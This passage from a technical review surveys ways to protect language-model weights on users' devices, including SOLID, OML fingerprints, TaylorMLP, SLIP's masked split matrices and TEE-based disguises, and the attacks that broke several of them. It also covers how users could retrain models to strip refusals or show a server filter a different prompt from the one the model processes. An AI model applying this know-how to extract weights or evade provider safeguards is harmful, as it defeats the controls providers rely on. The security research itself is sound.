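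The first test compares favorably with older designs that put a password in the prompt. El Feghali and colleagues cite work in which a few examples were enough to recover abilities locked that way. But invented biographies are unusually hard to recover with this kind of attack, because one person's salary or hobby can't be inferred from another's. By contrast, a user can teach the public version Spanish by training it on enough Spanish text, with or without the key. It matters more whether a hidden ability is easier to teach to the public version than to a model that never had it, and the attacks did not measure this for the language or the instructions.

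El Feghali and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They did not try systematic searches for the key or attacks that examine the model's activations, and they offer no cryptographic proof. Their models are also tiny by current standards, and they used harmless skills in place of dangerous ones that models of this size can't learn.

Even a perfect key would control who gets an ability but not what they do with it. An authorized user can run the unlocked model in private, like any open-weight model. If one user leaks the key, everyone who has downloaded the model can unlock it. The provider can't revoke the key, because the weights it unlocks are already public. With SOLID, an attacker at least has to rebuild the missing layers.

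### Asking permission for every prompt

Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, want a model that needs a new permission each time someone uses it. OML stands for open-access, monetizable and loyal. Users would download the model and run it locally, but it would work properly only with a token from the owner for that particular prompt. If x is the prompt, h(x) a code calculated from it and k the owner's secret key, the token is

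p = σ(h(x), k)

where σ is the formula that produces tokens. The user sends h(x) to the owner and gets p back if the owner approves. With the right token, the model's answer should be close to the original's. With any other, it should be much worse.

The obvious way to build this is a program that checks the token before running the model. Cheng and colleagues point out that a user who can read the program can simply delete the check. The check therefore has to be so entangled with the model's computation that removing it destroys the model. They prove three results about how far this can succeed:

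- No design is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited approved answers, because the answers alone eventually reveal what the model does.
- A secure design exists if developers can apply indistinguishability obfuscation to the model. This is a way of scrambling programs so thoroughly that nobody can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that do the same thing. Cheng and colleagues treat it as an ideal that practical methods can only approximate.
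- An owner has to limit the number of approved answers to less than c(d + log(1/δ))/ε². Here d measures the model's complexity, ε is the copy's average error, δ is the chance that copying fails and c is an unknown constant. To halve the error, an attacker needs about four times as many answers.

The third result is a mathematical version of the problem with distillation. It doesn't give a usable limit for any real model because c is unknown.

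Several practical designs approximate the ideal. Ordinary software obfuscation adds almost no overhead, but it has no proof of security and a skilled attacker might undo it. Protected hardware could check the tokens, if users trust its manufacturer and it has no flaws. Fully homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted numbers, has a proof of security but requires 1,000 to 100,000 times as much computation.

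OML 1.0, the version that Cheng and colleagues built, detects unauthorized use instead of blocking it. Before publishing a model, the owner trains it to give secret responses to secret prompts, called fingerprints. A company that hosts the model signs a license, deposits money and promises to report every use. Inspectors then send some of the secret prompts to the company's service. If the service returns the secret response and the company hasn't reported the use, the company loses its deposit.

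If a company hides a fraction a of its traffic, the chance of catching it with n prompts is 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ. If it hides 10%, 50 prompts give a 99.5% chance. A model with 7 billion weights could hold about 1,000 fingerprints with little loss of accuracy. A model with up to 2,000 fingerprints kept at least half of them after ordinary fine-tuning.

This could help owners collect fees from public services. It does little against misuse, because inspectors can't send prompts to someone running the model at home, and the model works without any token.

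A full OML system would let the provider cut off a user, which neither SOLID nor a Tiered Language Model can do on its own, but it would not necessarily let the provider screen prompts. Cheng and colleagues suggest that h(x) could be a cryptographic commitment, a code that fixes the prompt without revealing it. This protects the user's privacy, but a provider who sees only the code can't tell a dangerous request from a harmless one. To refuse specific requests, the provider would need either the prompt or a trustworthy program on the user's machine to check it.

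### Publishing a slower version

*Taylor Unswift* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) presents TaylorMLP, a method meant to hide a model's weights by publishing the results of calculations on them. It also slows the model on purpose. The method uses the Taylor series, which approximates a curve near a chosen point by adding up terms based on its slope, curvature and so on.

In part of each layer, the model adds a weight b to an input z, applies a fixed curve A, and multiplies the result by another weight w. Around a chosen point z₀, the series is

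w·A(z + b) ≈ θ₀ + θ₁(z − z₀) + θ₂(z − z₀)² + … + θ_N(z − z₀)^N

Each θ combines w with a property of the curve at z₀ + b. The developer publishes the θs instead of w and b. More terms make the answer more accurate but take longer to compute.

With four terms beyond the first, the protected version of Llama-3-8B matched the original's average accuracy on four tests and took 4.3 times as long per token. With eight terms, it took 10.5 times as long. Mistral-7B needed eight terms to come close to its original accuracy and took 8.7 times as long. Wang and colleagues intend the slow version as a trial. A user who wants full speed would have to ask the developer for the real weights and accept its conditions.

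The delay might deter a company that wants to serve thousands of customers, but it is a weak safeguard against misuse. Even at a tenth of its normal speed, Llama-3-8B produces about three tokens a second, so a 500-token answer takes less than three minutes. The slow model also runs entirely on the user's machine, with no filter or monitoring.

Wang and colleagues say that nobody can feasibly recover the original weights from the published numbers, but their experiments don't test this. They replaced the protected weights with random ones and retrained them, as the attacks on SOLID did, without using the θs. Mistral-7B then scored 12% on MMLU, about half the score expected from guessing, so the retraining seems to have damaged the model rather than seriously tested the protection.

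The TaylorMLP paper also says that the method blocks a common kind of fine-tuning, which requires the original weights. But the method disguises only about 1.3 billion of the 8 billion weights in Llama-3-8B, and users can read the rest. The experiments did not test whether training the readable weights would remove refusals.

*Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* later set out formal definitions for this kind of release, used TaylorMLP as its test case, and found weaknesses in the disguise that let a user extract the protected weights. That user then has an ordinary open-weight model that runs at full speed.

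## Splitting each weight matrix and masking the traffic

SOLID keeps whole layers secret. SLIP instead withholds a small piece of many of the matrices inside the layers. The user's machine holds the rest of each matrix and does most of the multiplying. A Microsoft team introduced SLIP in 2024 to stop customers from stealing a model that runs mostly on their own hardware. The server also disguises most of what it sends with random numbers, and this part of the design has a mathematical proof.

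### Dividing a matrix by importance

Most of a language model's arithmetic consists of multiplying lists of activations by matrices of weights. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, rewrites any matrix W as a sum of simpler ones:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σₙuₙvₙᵀ

In each term, v is a direction in the input, u is the direction in the output that it maps to, and σ, the singular value, is the strength of that mapping. The terms are ordered from strongest to weakest. In important layers of the models the team examined, the singular values fell off steeply, so the first few terms had far more effect than the rest.

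SLIP adds up the first k terms to make a secret matrix S, which stays on the server. The remaining terms make up an exposed matrix E, which goes to the client, so that W = S + E. For example, take W = [3 1; 1 3], where the semicolon separates the two rows. Its singular values are 4 and 2, and the two parts are

S = [2 2; 2 2] and E = [1 −1; −1 1]

Hiding one term is not enough, because the directions in the sum are all at right angles to each other and a user who knows all but one can work out the last. SLIP therefore requires at least two hidden terms (k ≥ 2). Even then, the exposed part narrows down what the secret part can be, and the team has no proof that the remaining uncertainty is enough to protect it.

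### Why the server masks its messages

If a stands for the activations, then Wa = Sa + Ea. In the simplest exchange, the server sends a to the client, computes Sa itself, and adds the Ea that the client returns. It then applies the layer's fixed activation function and moves on to the next matrix.

This leaks the secret because the client sees what goes into each matrix and what comes out after the curve. If the curve can be undone, each pair of input and output gives linear equations for the weights. In the example, the input (1, 0) produces (3, 1), which is the first column of W, and (0, 1) produces the second. Subtracting E from W leaves S. Larger matrices need more inputs, but ordinary use of the model supplies them.

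SLIP hides a from the client by adding a random list of numbers r, called a mask:

1. Before the user sends a prompt, the server picks r and computes a correction, c = Er.
2. During generation, the server sends a + r to the client and computes Sa.
3. The client returns E(a + r).
4. The server subtracts the correction. Since E(a + r) − Er = Ea, this leaves the product it wanted.
5. The server adds Sa and applies the activation function.

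The table follows the example through these steps with a = (5, 2) and r = (4, 9).

| Machine | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Server, in advance | c = Er | (−5, 5) |
| Server | a + r | (9, 11) |
| Client | E(a + r) | (−2, 2) |
| Server | subtract c | (3, −3) |
| Server | Sa | (14, 14) |
| Server | add the last two results | (17, 11) |

Multiplying W by (5, 2) directly also gives (17, 11), but the client has seen only (9, 11).

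With ordinary arithmetic, a masked value still gives a hint about the activation, because a very large masked value suggests a large activation. SLIP prevents this by using whole numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. If the numbers run from 0 to 100, a masked value of 9 could be an activation of 5 with a mask of 4, or an activation of 50 with a mask of 60. Every activation is equally compatible with what the client sees, provided the server uses each mask only once. If it reused one, the client could subtract one message from the other and learn the difference between the two sets of activations.

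*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) had already used one-time masks with precomputed corrections, but to keep prompts private rather than to keep weights secret. Its TEE passed multiplications to a faster chip in the same machine, which could read the weights but not the customer's data. With masks and checks against tampering, this ran 4 to 11 times as fast as keeping all the work in the TEE. Rounding everything to whole numbers lowered accuracy by less than 0.5%. Classifying a single picture with one neural network moved more than 50 MB between the TEE and the chip. Tramèr and Boneh thought that much traffic would be prohibitive if the two parts were not in the same place, and SLIP puts its two parts at opposite ends of a network connection.

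### The cost of the masks

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the client does about 16.8 million multiplications per token. With k = 10, the server does 10 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 81,920, about 0.5% as many. With k = 50, the setting the team found sufficient, the server does 2.4% as many.

These figures leave out the corrections. To compute Er, the server must multiply the whole exposed matrix by the mask, which takes the same 16.8 million multiplications that the split was meant to avoid. Every token also needs a new correction. The server can prepare corrections when demand is low and in large batches, which use its chips efficiently, but it can't skip them. The server therefore saves arithmetic only on the matrices that the client runs whole.

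The team worked through an example based on LLaMA2-7B, treating all its matrices as 4,096 by 4,096. They split all seven matrices in ten of the 32 layers, or 70 of the 224 matrices. Preparing the corrections would take about 31% of the arithmetic needed to run the whole model. The corrections would occupy about 1.1 MB per token at four bytes per number, or nearly 600 MB for a 500-token answer, and roughly that much data would cross the network in each direction. Cunningham's split, which sends activations only once each way per token, needs about 4 MB for such an answer.

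For this example, the team estimated a total delay of 222 milliseconds, including 150 for the client's computing and 71 for the network. They calculated this figure rather than measuring it, and it is much too low because it counts the 35-millisecond network delay only once. The server needs the result from one matrix before it can start on the next, so seventy exchanges would take about 2.5 seconds per token. Some matrices in a layer share an input and could share an exchange, but that would still leave four exchanges per layer, or 1.4 seconds per token.

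The estimate also puts the data for a 32-token prompt at 1.8 million numbers, but the team's formula gives 18.5 million. Sending 18.5 million numbers at the assumed speed of 25 MB a second takes 3 seconds. With both corrections, the first token would arrive after about 5 seconds and each later token would take 1.5 to 2.5 seconds. A 500-token answer would take at least 12 minutes, compared with one minute in Cunningham's test. The team recommends splitting very few layers when users expect an immediate reply, and keeps the heavier settings for background work such as summarizing or indexing documents.

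### Whether the exposed part is useless

The team tested the split on LLaMA2-7B, Phi-2 and GPT-2 Small. They removed the strongest terms from one kind of matrix in a single layer and measured the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text. In each model, for at least a few kinds of matrix, removing fewer than ten terms raised perplexity from about 10 to thousands. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so a model with a perplexity in the thousands is practically useless.

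Those results are averages over all the layers of each model, so a few layers with disastrous results can raise them a lot. The most sensitive kinds of matrix differed between models, so the team recommends splitting every matrix in the chosen layers. To choose the layers, they skipped one to seven at a time. Skipping early layers did the most damage and skipping the last ones did somewhat less, so they favor splitting layers at both ends. The finding about early layers agrees with the experiments on SOLID.

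To test how easily an attacker could repair the exposed part of Phi-2, the team fine-tuned it on Alpaca, a public set of about 52,000 instructions and answers. They made ten passes through the data, using five versions of the split and a model with random weights for comparison. They used LoRA, which adds a small correction to each matrix. LoRA suits this test because the correction has the same general form as the piece SLIP removes. Every version started at the level of random guessing, and how much ability fine-tuning restored depended on how much of the model the client held. The team considers the version with ten split layers and k = 50 efficient and robust.

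The test simulated a weaker attack than a real customer could make. The simulated thief used public text and never queried the complete model, but a real customer could also train on that model's answers. The data set was also small, about the size of the main one used against SOLID.

### What the proof covers

Cheng and colleagues modeled OML on ideal program scrambling. *SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) explains why SLIP doesn't rely on it. The paper cites one estimate that scrambling a program that only checks whether 32 bits are all 1 would take 23.5 minutes, and that the scrambled program would fill 11.6 GB and take 77 seconds to run.

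SLIP's formal security proof replaces the server's masked messages with random numbers. The client can't tell the difference, so it can't learn anything from the real messages that it couldn't also learn from the exposed weights, the prompts and the answers. This holds however much computing power the client has. In practice, a server would generate its masks with a cryptographic random-number generator, so the guarantee would also depend on nobody being able to predict the generator's output.

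The proof assumes an "honest but curious" user, who follows the procedure but tries to learn from everything the client receives. It also assumes that the split itself is safe. Jain and colleagues call a split safe if an attacker who has the exposed part and can query the model can't build a noticeably better copy than one who can only query it. They measure quality by the model's average error, or risk. A copy is within ε of the original if

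risk(copy) ≤ (1 + ε) × risk(original)

If the original's risk is 2.0 and ε is 0.1, for example, the copy's risk can be at most 2.2.

Nobody has proved that singular value decomposition produces a safe split. Jain and colleagues describe it as a heuristic, supported by experiments on perplexity and fine-tuning. Their definition of safety counts any attack whose running time grows no faster than some power of the model's size, which could include training a complete copy from scratch on the model's answers. A split that cut the computation needed for copying by a factor of a hundred might therefore still count as safe. A more useful standard in practice, suggested in a footnote, is whether the attack takes much less computation than retraining the model.

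Even with a safe split, the proof offers no protection against black-box extraction, so a customer can still distill the model from its answers.

The proof also covers only basic networks in which every layer is split, a simpler system than the one the team would deploy. For language models, SLIP leaves most layers unsplit, and the server sends the client unmasked activations whenever the next layer is one of these. The proof doesn't cover those messages, which give the client some of the information that the masks hide elsewhere.

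### Checking the client's arithmetic

A dishonest client could return a wrong product and watch how the answer changes. Jain and colleagues add a check that catches this without repeating the multiplication. In advance, the server picks a secret list of random numbers z and computes zE. When the client returns y in response to the masked activations, the server tests whether

z · y = (zE) · (a + r)

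In the earlier example, suppose z is (2, 5), so zE is (−3, 3). The masked activations (9, 11) give −27 + 33 = 6 on the right. The correct reply, (−2, 2), gives −4 + 10 = 6 on the left and passes. A false reply of (−2, 3) gives −4 + 15 = 11, which doesn't match, so the server stops.

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the check takes 8,192 multiplications. A wrong reply can pass by luck, but the chance that the server accepts a wrong final answer is at most L/pˢ, where L is the number of split matrices, s is the number of secret lists for each matrix, and p is the prime at which numbers wrap around. With 224 matrices, one list for each and a prime of about 2 billion, that is about one in 10 million. A second list for each matrix lowers the chance to about one in 20 quadrillion.

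*Slalom* uses the same kind of check. Tramèr and Boneh showed that the secret lists, unlike the masks, can be reused many times, so the check adds much less preparation than the masks do. The chance of missing an error grows at most in proportion to the number of uses.

Jain and colleagues report no experiments. They also leave implementers to deal with poor random numbers and side channels, such as timing or power use, that can leak secrets.

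### The danger of reusing masks

Computing corrections is slow, so designers have a strong incentive to reuse them. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) examines systems that keep secrets in a TEE on the user's device and send masked numbers to the device's graphics chip. In a test with LLaMA-3 8B and a 128-token prompt, computing a new correction for every mask delayed the first token by 187 seconds. A common shortcut reduced the delay to 3.6 seconds.

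With the shortcut, the TEE typically stores ten masks and their corrections. For each message, it mixes the masks in new random proportions to make a new mask. Mixing the corrections in the same proportions gives the new mask's correction, so the TEE never has to multiply by the large matrix again.

The mixtures look different every time but can vary in only ten independent ways. Carlini and colleagues used the same kind of regularity to find the width of commercial models from their scores. Saini and colleagues showed that a user who collects enough messages can identify the pattern, separate the masks from the data and recover the secrets that protect the weights. The method doesn't require any flaw in the TEE.

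In simulations of one such design, recovering the secrets of a single layer took about 6 minutes for LLaMA-3 8B and 101 minutes for a model with 405 billion weights. The rebuilt 8B model scored 82.34% on grade-school math, the same as the original, and generated 240 tokens a second instead of 18 because it no longer needed the TEE. Storing more masks only made the attack take proportionally longer. The same weakness defeated the tamper checks of two other systems, Soter and TSQP, which hide test inputs built from a fixed set among the real data. The check in *SLIP-SEC* works differently, since its secret lists never leave the server.

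SLIP as specified doesn't have this flaw, because it draws a fresh mask each time and computes the full correction. Saini and colleagues list SLIP among designs that mask data and later remove the mask's effect, but they attacked other systems and don't name SLIP among those they consider susceptible. One remedy they suggest is for a trusted server to supply the device with single-use masks, though they warn that this creates a dependence on the network. SLIP's server already prepares such masks, and SLIP has the same drawback.

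A real deployment could still bring the flaw back. SLIP's latency estimate appears to allow for mixing 50 noise vectors at each split matrix instead of computing a full correction. If those vectors came from a fixed set, the masks would have the same weakness and the proof would no longer apply. *SLIM*, a 2026 paper on other ways to disguise weights, describes a similar dilemma in which frequent exchanges with the protected hardware slow down the schemes that have security guarantees, while the efficient schemes are insecure.

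### Where a filter could go

SLIP gives both the server and the client the prompt and the answer. The provider could therefore run ordinary text filters, keep logs and refuse a request before sending any masked activations. The Microsoft team was concerned with theft and doesn't propose these safeguards. Users would get neither private prompts nor offline use, so the provider would benefit most, since its customers would supply much of the computing.

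The filter would also have to see the same prompt the model processes. If the client runs the first layers whole, a dishonest user could show the server a harmless prompt and feed the model a different one. Splitting and checking the first layer would prevent this. Splitting the last layer would let the server screen each token before the client receives it. The team already favors splitting layers at both ends, though for a different reason.

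The check on the client's arithmetic could also help preserve the refusals trained into the model. A SLIP server that split and checked every matrix would reject products computed with altered weights, so its customers, unlike SOLID's, couldn't retrain the model and keep using it. They could still try to get past the refusals with carefully worded prompts.

This protection would add long delays and a lot of computation. With all 32 layers of LLaMA2-7B split, each token would need at least 128 exchanges, or about 4.5 seconds at 35 milliseconds each. Preparing the corrections would take as much arithmetic as running the whole model, so the provider would do less work by hosting it. With only ten layers split, the other 22 would run unchecked on the client, where the user could change them.

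## A protected processor on the user's device

SLIP is slow largely because its two parts communicate over a network. Many other designs put the withheld part in a TEE inside the user's phone or computer, close to the graphics chip (GPU) that does most of the computing. Researchers call this a TEE-shielded partition. The prompt can stay on the device, and the model can work offline. Nearly all of the researchers developed it to stop customers from stealing a model, so their tests measure how good a copy a thief can make.

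### Why the whole model doesn't fit

Running the entire model inside the TEE would be the simplest design, but it would usually be slow. The most common TEEs, such as Intel's SGX in computers and Arm's TrustZone in phones, are part of the main processor, which multiplies matrices much more slowly than a GPU. The GPUs that have their own protection are mostly server chips. TEEs on users' devices also tend to have little protected memory, often about 128 MB, while Mistral 7B takes up 14 GB. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a related dilemma on phones, where keeping the weights in protected memory between requests makes answers faster but uses memory inefficiently.

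*No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) measured how much slower models ran in a TEE than on a GPU, using a desktop computer with SGX. ResNet18, an image classifier, processed 289 pictures a second on the GPU and fewer than 8 in the TEE. Across three classifiers, the TEE was 38 to 76 times slower.

A typical design therefore leaves the matrix multiplications to the GPU and runs only the light steps, such as rescaling activations or applying a fixed curve to them, in the TEE. The GPU receives obfuscated weights, which a secret transformation has disguised. If X stands for the activations, W for the real weights and W̃ for the disguised ones, the GPU computes XW̃ and the TEE applies a secret correction R that recovers the right answer:

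R(XW̃) = XW

Suppose the TEE takes the matrix from the SLIP example, W = [3 1; 1 3], multiplies the first column by 10 and the second by 2, then swaps them, which gives W̃ = [2 30; 6 10]. For the activations (5, 2), the GPU returns (22, 170). The TEE divides these by 2 and 10 and swaps them back to get (17, 11), the same result as multiplying (5, 2) by W.

The correction must take little computation, or the GPU saves the TEE no work. Adding an independent random number to every weight would hide the weights very well, but *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that removing the effect of those numbers takes as much arithmetic as the original multiplication. The TEE can use corrections prepared in advance, but Saini and colleagues showed that reusing them exposes the secrets. Most designers have therefore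 either disguised the weights only lightly or left many of them undisguised.

### Shielding selected parts

Early designs put selected parts of a model in the TEE, on the assumption that an attacker would learn little more from the rest than from the model's answers. Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption on five designs. Their attacker started with a public model of the same or an equivalent architecture, copied in whatever weights the GPU exposed, and trained the result on the protected model's answers. The number of queries was less than 1% of the size of the original training set.

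The table shows the accuracy of the surrogates for a ResNet18 that sorts pictures into 100 categories. The last column is an average over 12 combinations of model and data set, relative to a black-box attack on a model that runs entirely in the TEE. TEESLICE is the alternative that Zhang and colleagues proposed.

| Design | What the TEE protects | Surrogate of ResNet18 | Average, relative to black-box |
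|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | nothing | 81.6% | 4.28× |
| ShadowNet | light steps; disguises the other weights | 78.5% | 4.28× |
| Serdab | first four layers | 78.0% | 4.03× |
| DarkneTZ | last layer | 70.1% | 3.92× |
| Magnitude | largest 1% of weights, plus light steps | 74.8% | 3.91× |
| Soter | random 20% of layers; rescales the rest | 79.3% | 3.76× |
| TEESLICE | all privately trained weights, plus light steps | 10.9% | 1.23× |
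| Whole model in the TEE | everything | 15.4% | 1.00× |

All five earlier designs leaked nearly as much as an unprotected model. Putting more of the model in the TEE helped, but four of the designs needed an average of 82% to 95% of the model's arithmetic there to match full shielding. The fifth, ShadowNet, has no setting for how much of the model goes in the TEE. The amount needed also varied unpredictably between models and data sets.

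These results look much worse than SOLID's, probably because of the attacker's starting point. SOLID's attacker filled the missing layers with random numbers, while this one used layers from a public model, which were probably already close to the private ones. A company that fine-tunes a public model and hides a few of its layers may therefore have hidden very little.

### Keeping private training separate

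Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to the order of work. Fine-tuning a public model on private data changes weights throughout the model, so no later division can separate the private ones cleanly. TEESLICE divides the model before training:

1. The developer takes a public model and leaves its weights unchanged. This is the backbone, and its matrix multiplications run on the GPU.
2. The developer adds small private "slices". Each takes the output of one backbone layer and passes its own result to a later one. Only the slices learn from the private data.
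3. The developer repeatedly removes the least important slices and retrains the others, as long as accuracy stays within 1% of the original model's.
4. The remaining slices run in the TEE, along with the backbone's light steps.

One-time masks hide the activations that go to the GPU, as in *Slalom*, and a similar arithmetic check can catch false results.

On average, the TEE did about 5% of the arithmetic, less than a tenth of what the other designs needed for the same protection. On the desktop computer, ResNet18 processed 47 to 65 images a second, depending on the task. That is at least six times as fast as running everything in the TEE, but about a fifth as fast as the unprotected model. These speeds don't count the time spent preparing corrections for the masks.

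The exposed part of a TEESLICE model is a public model, so it gives an attacker nothing new. The method works less well when the protected model is far more capable than any public one, because the slices would have to supply most of the ability and might be too large for the TEE.

Language models can be split similarly, with private LoRA corrections in the TEE and the public model on the GPU. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *AegisGuard* that communication between the TEE and the rest of the machine then causes too much delay. Their design protects only the corrections that would help a thief most and moves the others to the GPU, which is faster but leaves some private corrections outside the TEE.

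### Authorizing every request

Li, Xie and colleagues (2024) objected in *TransLinkGuard* that protecting only the private additions leaves other weights unprotected, though the model needs them just as much. Their method protects every layer. Before releasing the model, the developer shuffles the rows of each layer's matrices into a secret order, so that a layer works only if its activations arrive in the same order.

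On the device, the TEE rearranges the activations between layers, from one layer's order to the order the next layer requires. One-time masks hide the rearrangement from the GPU. Someone who copies the file has all the numbers in the matrices, but without the TEE every locked layer receives scrambled input. A layer with 4,096 activations has 4,096 × 4,095 × … × 1 possible orders, far too many to try.

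Li and colleagues call this request-level authorization, because no request works unless the TEE takes part. They contrast it with a key that the provider hands over once, after which anyone can copy the unlocked model along with the key. CoreGuard, a 2025 design by several of the same researchers, also relies on the TEE for authorization.

TransLinkGuard did well in its own tests. A version of LLaMA2-7B fine-tuned on grade-school math scored 42.7%, while the surrogate scored 0.5% and the black-box reference 1.0%. The extra work in the TEE was less than 0.1% of the model's arithmetic for all five models tested, though Li and colleagues counted operations and did not measure delays. The attackers in these tests knew the model's design and had some training data, and one version of the attack tried to learn the TEE's part of the computation. None of the attackers tried to work out the secret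 order by comparing the shuffled weights with those of the public model.

### Recognizing weights behind a disguise

A year later, *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) showed how much such a comparison reveals. Each column of a matrix is a list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow with a length and a direction. Fine-tuning usually changes the direction only slightly. Rescaling a column changes the arrow's length, and shuffling changes its place in the matrix, but neither changes its direction.

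In the earlier example, the disguised columns are (2, 6) and (30, 10). Suppose the public model's columns are (2.9, 1.1) and (1.2, 2.8). The column (30, 10) is much longer than (2.9, 1.1) but points in almost the same direction, so the two belong together. Real columns contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, so unrelated columns rarely point in nearly the same direction by chance. A thief can therefore match each column separately, without trying the enormous number of possible orders.

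Their attack, ArrowMatch, uses this similarity to undo the shuffling, then corrects the lengths by training on a small number of the model's answers. It worked against five widely used lightweight designs. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) lists both TransLinkGuard and CoreGuard among the methods with this weakness.

Wang and colleagues proposed a remedy called ArrowCloak, which changes the directions too. If wᵢ is a column of the real matrix, the GPU receives

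w̃ᵢ = pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv

in shuffled order. Here v is a secret direction shared by all the columns of the matrix, and pᵢ and qᵢ are secret numbers that differ from column to column. To correct the GPU's result, the TEE needs only one extra product, X times v. On an actual SGX device, Wang and colleagues measured 2.83 times less overhead than with the whole model in the TEE.

*LoRO*, another 2025 design, by Xiong, Sun and colleagues, changes every weight in the matrix W by adding a mask. The mask is the product of two thin matrices, A and B, so the GPU receives W + ABᵀ. The TEE can compute the correction from the thin matrices. If each has two columns and W is 4,096 by 4,096, the correction takes 16,384 multiplications per token instead of 16.8 million. Xiong and colleagues reported that surrogates reached 0.94 times the black-box accuracy, compared with at least 3.37 times for earlier methods. LoRO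 made the model about 1.5 times slower, while full shielding made it 112 times slower.

### How the new disguises failed

In August 2026, Liu and colleagues broke ArrowCloak. They began with the mathematical argument for its security, which relied on learning with errors, a problem that underlies much of modern cryptography. The problem is to recover secret numbers from equations with small random errors. To prove that a disguise is at least as hard to undo, one must show that any method of undoing it would also solve learning with errors. Wang and colleagues had only rewritten ArrowCloak's equations in a similar form. The rewritten version also scaled its numbers inconsistently, and the numbers lacked the randomness that the problem requires. *MOSAIC*, a paper released at about the same time, also found a flaw in the argument.

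ArrowCloak's disguise was easy to remove, which doesn't follow from its faulty proof alone. The method moves all the columns of a matrix along the same line, which leaves a strong pattern across the matrix. An observer can estimate the line from that pattern and ignore all differences along it. The rest of each column still resembles its counterpart in the public model.

The attack needed no queries or training data, and it took less than 12 seconds on BERT-base, a small language model. Liu and colleagues tested six combinations of model and task, and the attack matched at least 99.9% of the columns in each. A BERT model that judges whether film reviews are positive or negative scored 91.6%, and its copy scored 91.9%. For GPT-2 on the same task, the scores were 90.8% and 91.1%. An image classifier scored 92.4%, and its copy scored 90.8%.

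Adding more secret directions weakens the attack but gives the TEE more work. The table shows how often the copy of the BERT model agreed with the original. With only two possible answers, a copy that guessed at random would agree about half the time.

| Secret directions | Extra work in the TEE, as a share of running all the protected multiplications there | Agreement with the original |
|---|---|---|
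| 1 | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| 64 | 12.5% | 95.5% |
| 128 | 25% | 90.0% |
| 256 | 50% | 74.4% |
| 512 | 100% | 48.1% |

By the time the copy was useless, the TEE was doing as much arithmetic as if it had no help from the GPU.

Zhou and colleagues found in September that the problem went well beyond ArrowCloak. They showed that the disguises in seven published designs are all special cases of one formula:

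W̃ = (W + S + L) D Π

S changes only a few individual weights. L is a mask built from thin matrices, so it changes the columns only along a few shared directions. D rescales the columns and Π shuffles them, but neither mixes one column with another. Each part is easy to undo because it leaves most of the matrix's structure alone. The column directions therefore survive any combination of the four, and a public model helps a thief recognize them.

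Their attack, Collapse, removes the masks, matches the columns to the public model's, and repairs the remaining errors by fine-tuning on at most 1% of the original training data. They tested it on four models, the largest being Qwen2.5-1.5B, with about 1.5 billion weights. The table's middle column gives this model's results on a test of whether a sentence answers a question. The black-box reference is the public model fine-tuned on the same small amount of data, without using the disguised weights.

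| Protection | Surrogate of Qwen2.5-1.5B | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8% | 91.1% |
| NNSplitter (changes a few weights) | 93.2% | 90.5% |
| TSQP (rescales) | 94.1% | 90.5% |
| TransLinkGuard (shuffles) | 93.0% | 90.6% |
| LoRO (adds a mask from thin matrices) | 93.4% | 90.6% |
| ArrowCloak (rescales, masks and shuffles) | 93.0% | 90.3% |
| All four changes together | 92.3% | 90.0% |
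| *Black-box reference* | *67.6%* | *62.5%* |

Zhou and colleagues ran each test once, so the small differences between the designs mean little. But the gap between every design and the black-box reference is much too large to be due to chance.

Changing the disguise regularly, a common precaution, can make it easier to remove. Each change gives the user another copy of the same weights in a different disguise, and the user can compare the copies to see which parts belong to the disguise. Collapse uses four such copies to remove the masks.

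### The newest defence

Zhou and colleagues also propose a stronger disguise that mixes the columns. In their tests, each column the GPU receives combines two real ones, so it no longer points in the direction of either. The method mixes the rows in a similar way and rearranges the activations to match. An earlier design, GroupCover, also mixes columns but groups them by similarity, and Zhou and colleagues warn that a public model may help a thief guess the groups.

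In nine tests, surrogates of models with the new disguise averaged 62.2% accuracy, almost the same as the black-box reference of 62.4%. With the most protective earlier disguise in each test, surrogates averaged 89.7%. But one surrogate of a Qwen model with half a billion weights scored 66.9% against the new disguise, above its black-box reference of 51.2%.

The new disguise takes about as long as ArrowCloak, but both are slow in the prototype. One of BERT-base's 12 layers took 0.9 seconds to process 768 tokens, and the GPU's calculations took only about 5 milliseconds of that. The rest went to disguising data, moving it between the TEE and the GPU, and correcting the results. The code in the TEE was written in Python, so a more efficient program could probably reduce the delay.

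Zhou and colleagues say they tested the new disguise only against the existing version of Collapse, without adapting the attack to it, and they claim no general guarantee. ArrowCloak had also reduced the best attack of its time to nearly the black-box level, but its protection lasted about a year.

### Models with no public ancestor

In all these experiments, the protected model was fine-tuned from a public one, and the attacker knows which. The developer of a frontier model has usually trained it from scratch and never published an earlier version. In that case, the attacker has no similar weights to compare it with.

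Liu and colleagues tested whether the attack works with the wrong public model. With the version of GPT-2 that the developer had fine-tuned, the attack matched every column and produced a copy with 91.1% accuracy. With an independently trained GPT-2 of the same design, it matched only 0.09% of the columns and the copy's accuracy was 51.8%, close to guessing, so knowing a model's design is not enough for this attack.

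Even if a model has no public ancestor, the other layers of its disguise may be vulnerable. Both 2026 attacks recover the shared masks from patterns in the disguised weights, before matching any columns to the public model. Without an ancestor, the remaining protection might consist only of shuffling, rescaling and perhaps a few altered weights. There appears to be no published test of whether that would be enough. A developer could also create an ancestor by publishing an early version of a model and then training it further in private.

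A model built from a public one is usually less worrying for misuse, because an attacker can already download the public model. The disguise protects only what the private training added. It would have to protect much more in a frontier model, which would also be far larger than anything in these experiments, most of which used models with fewer than 2 billion weights.

### A licence check or a safeguard

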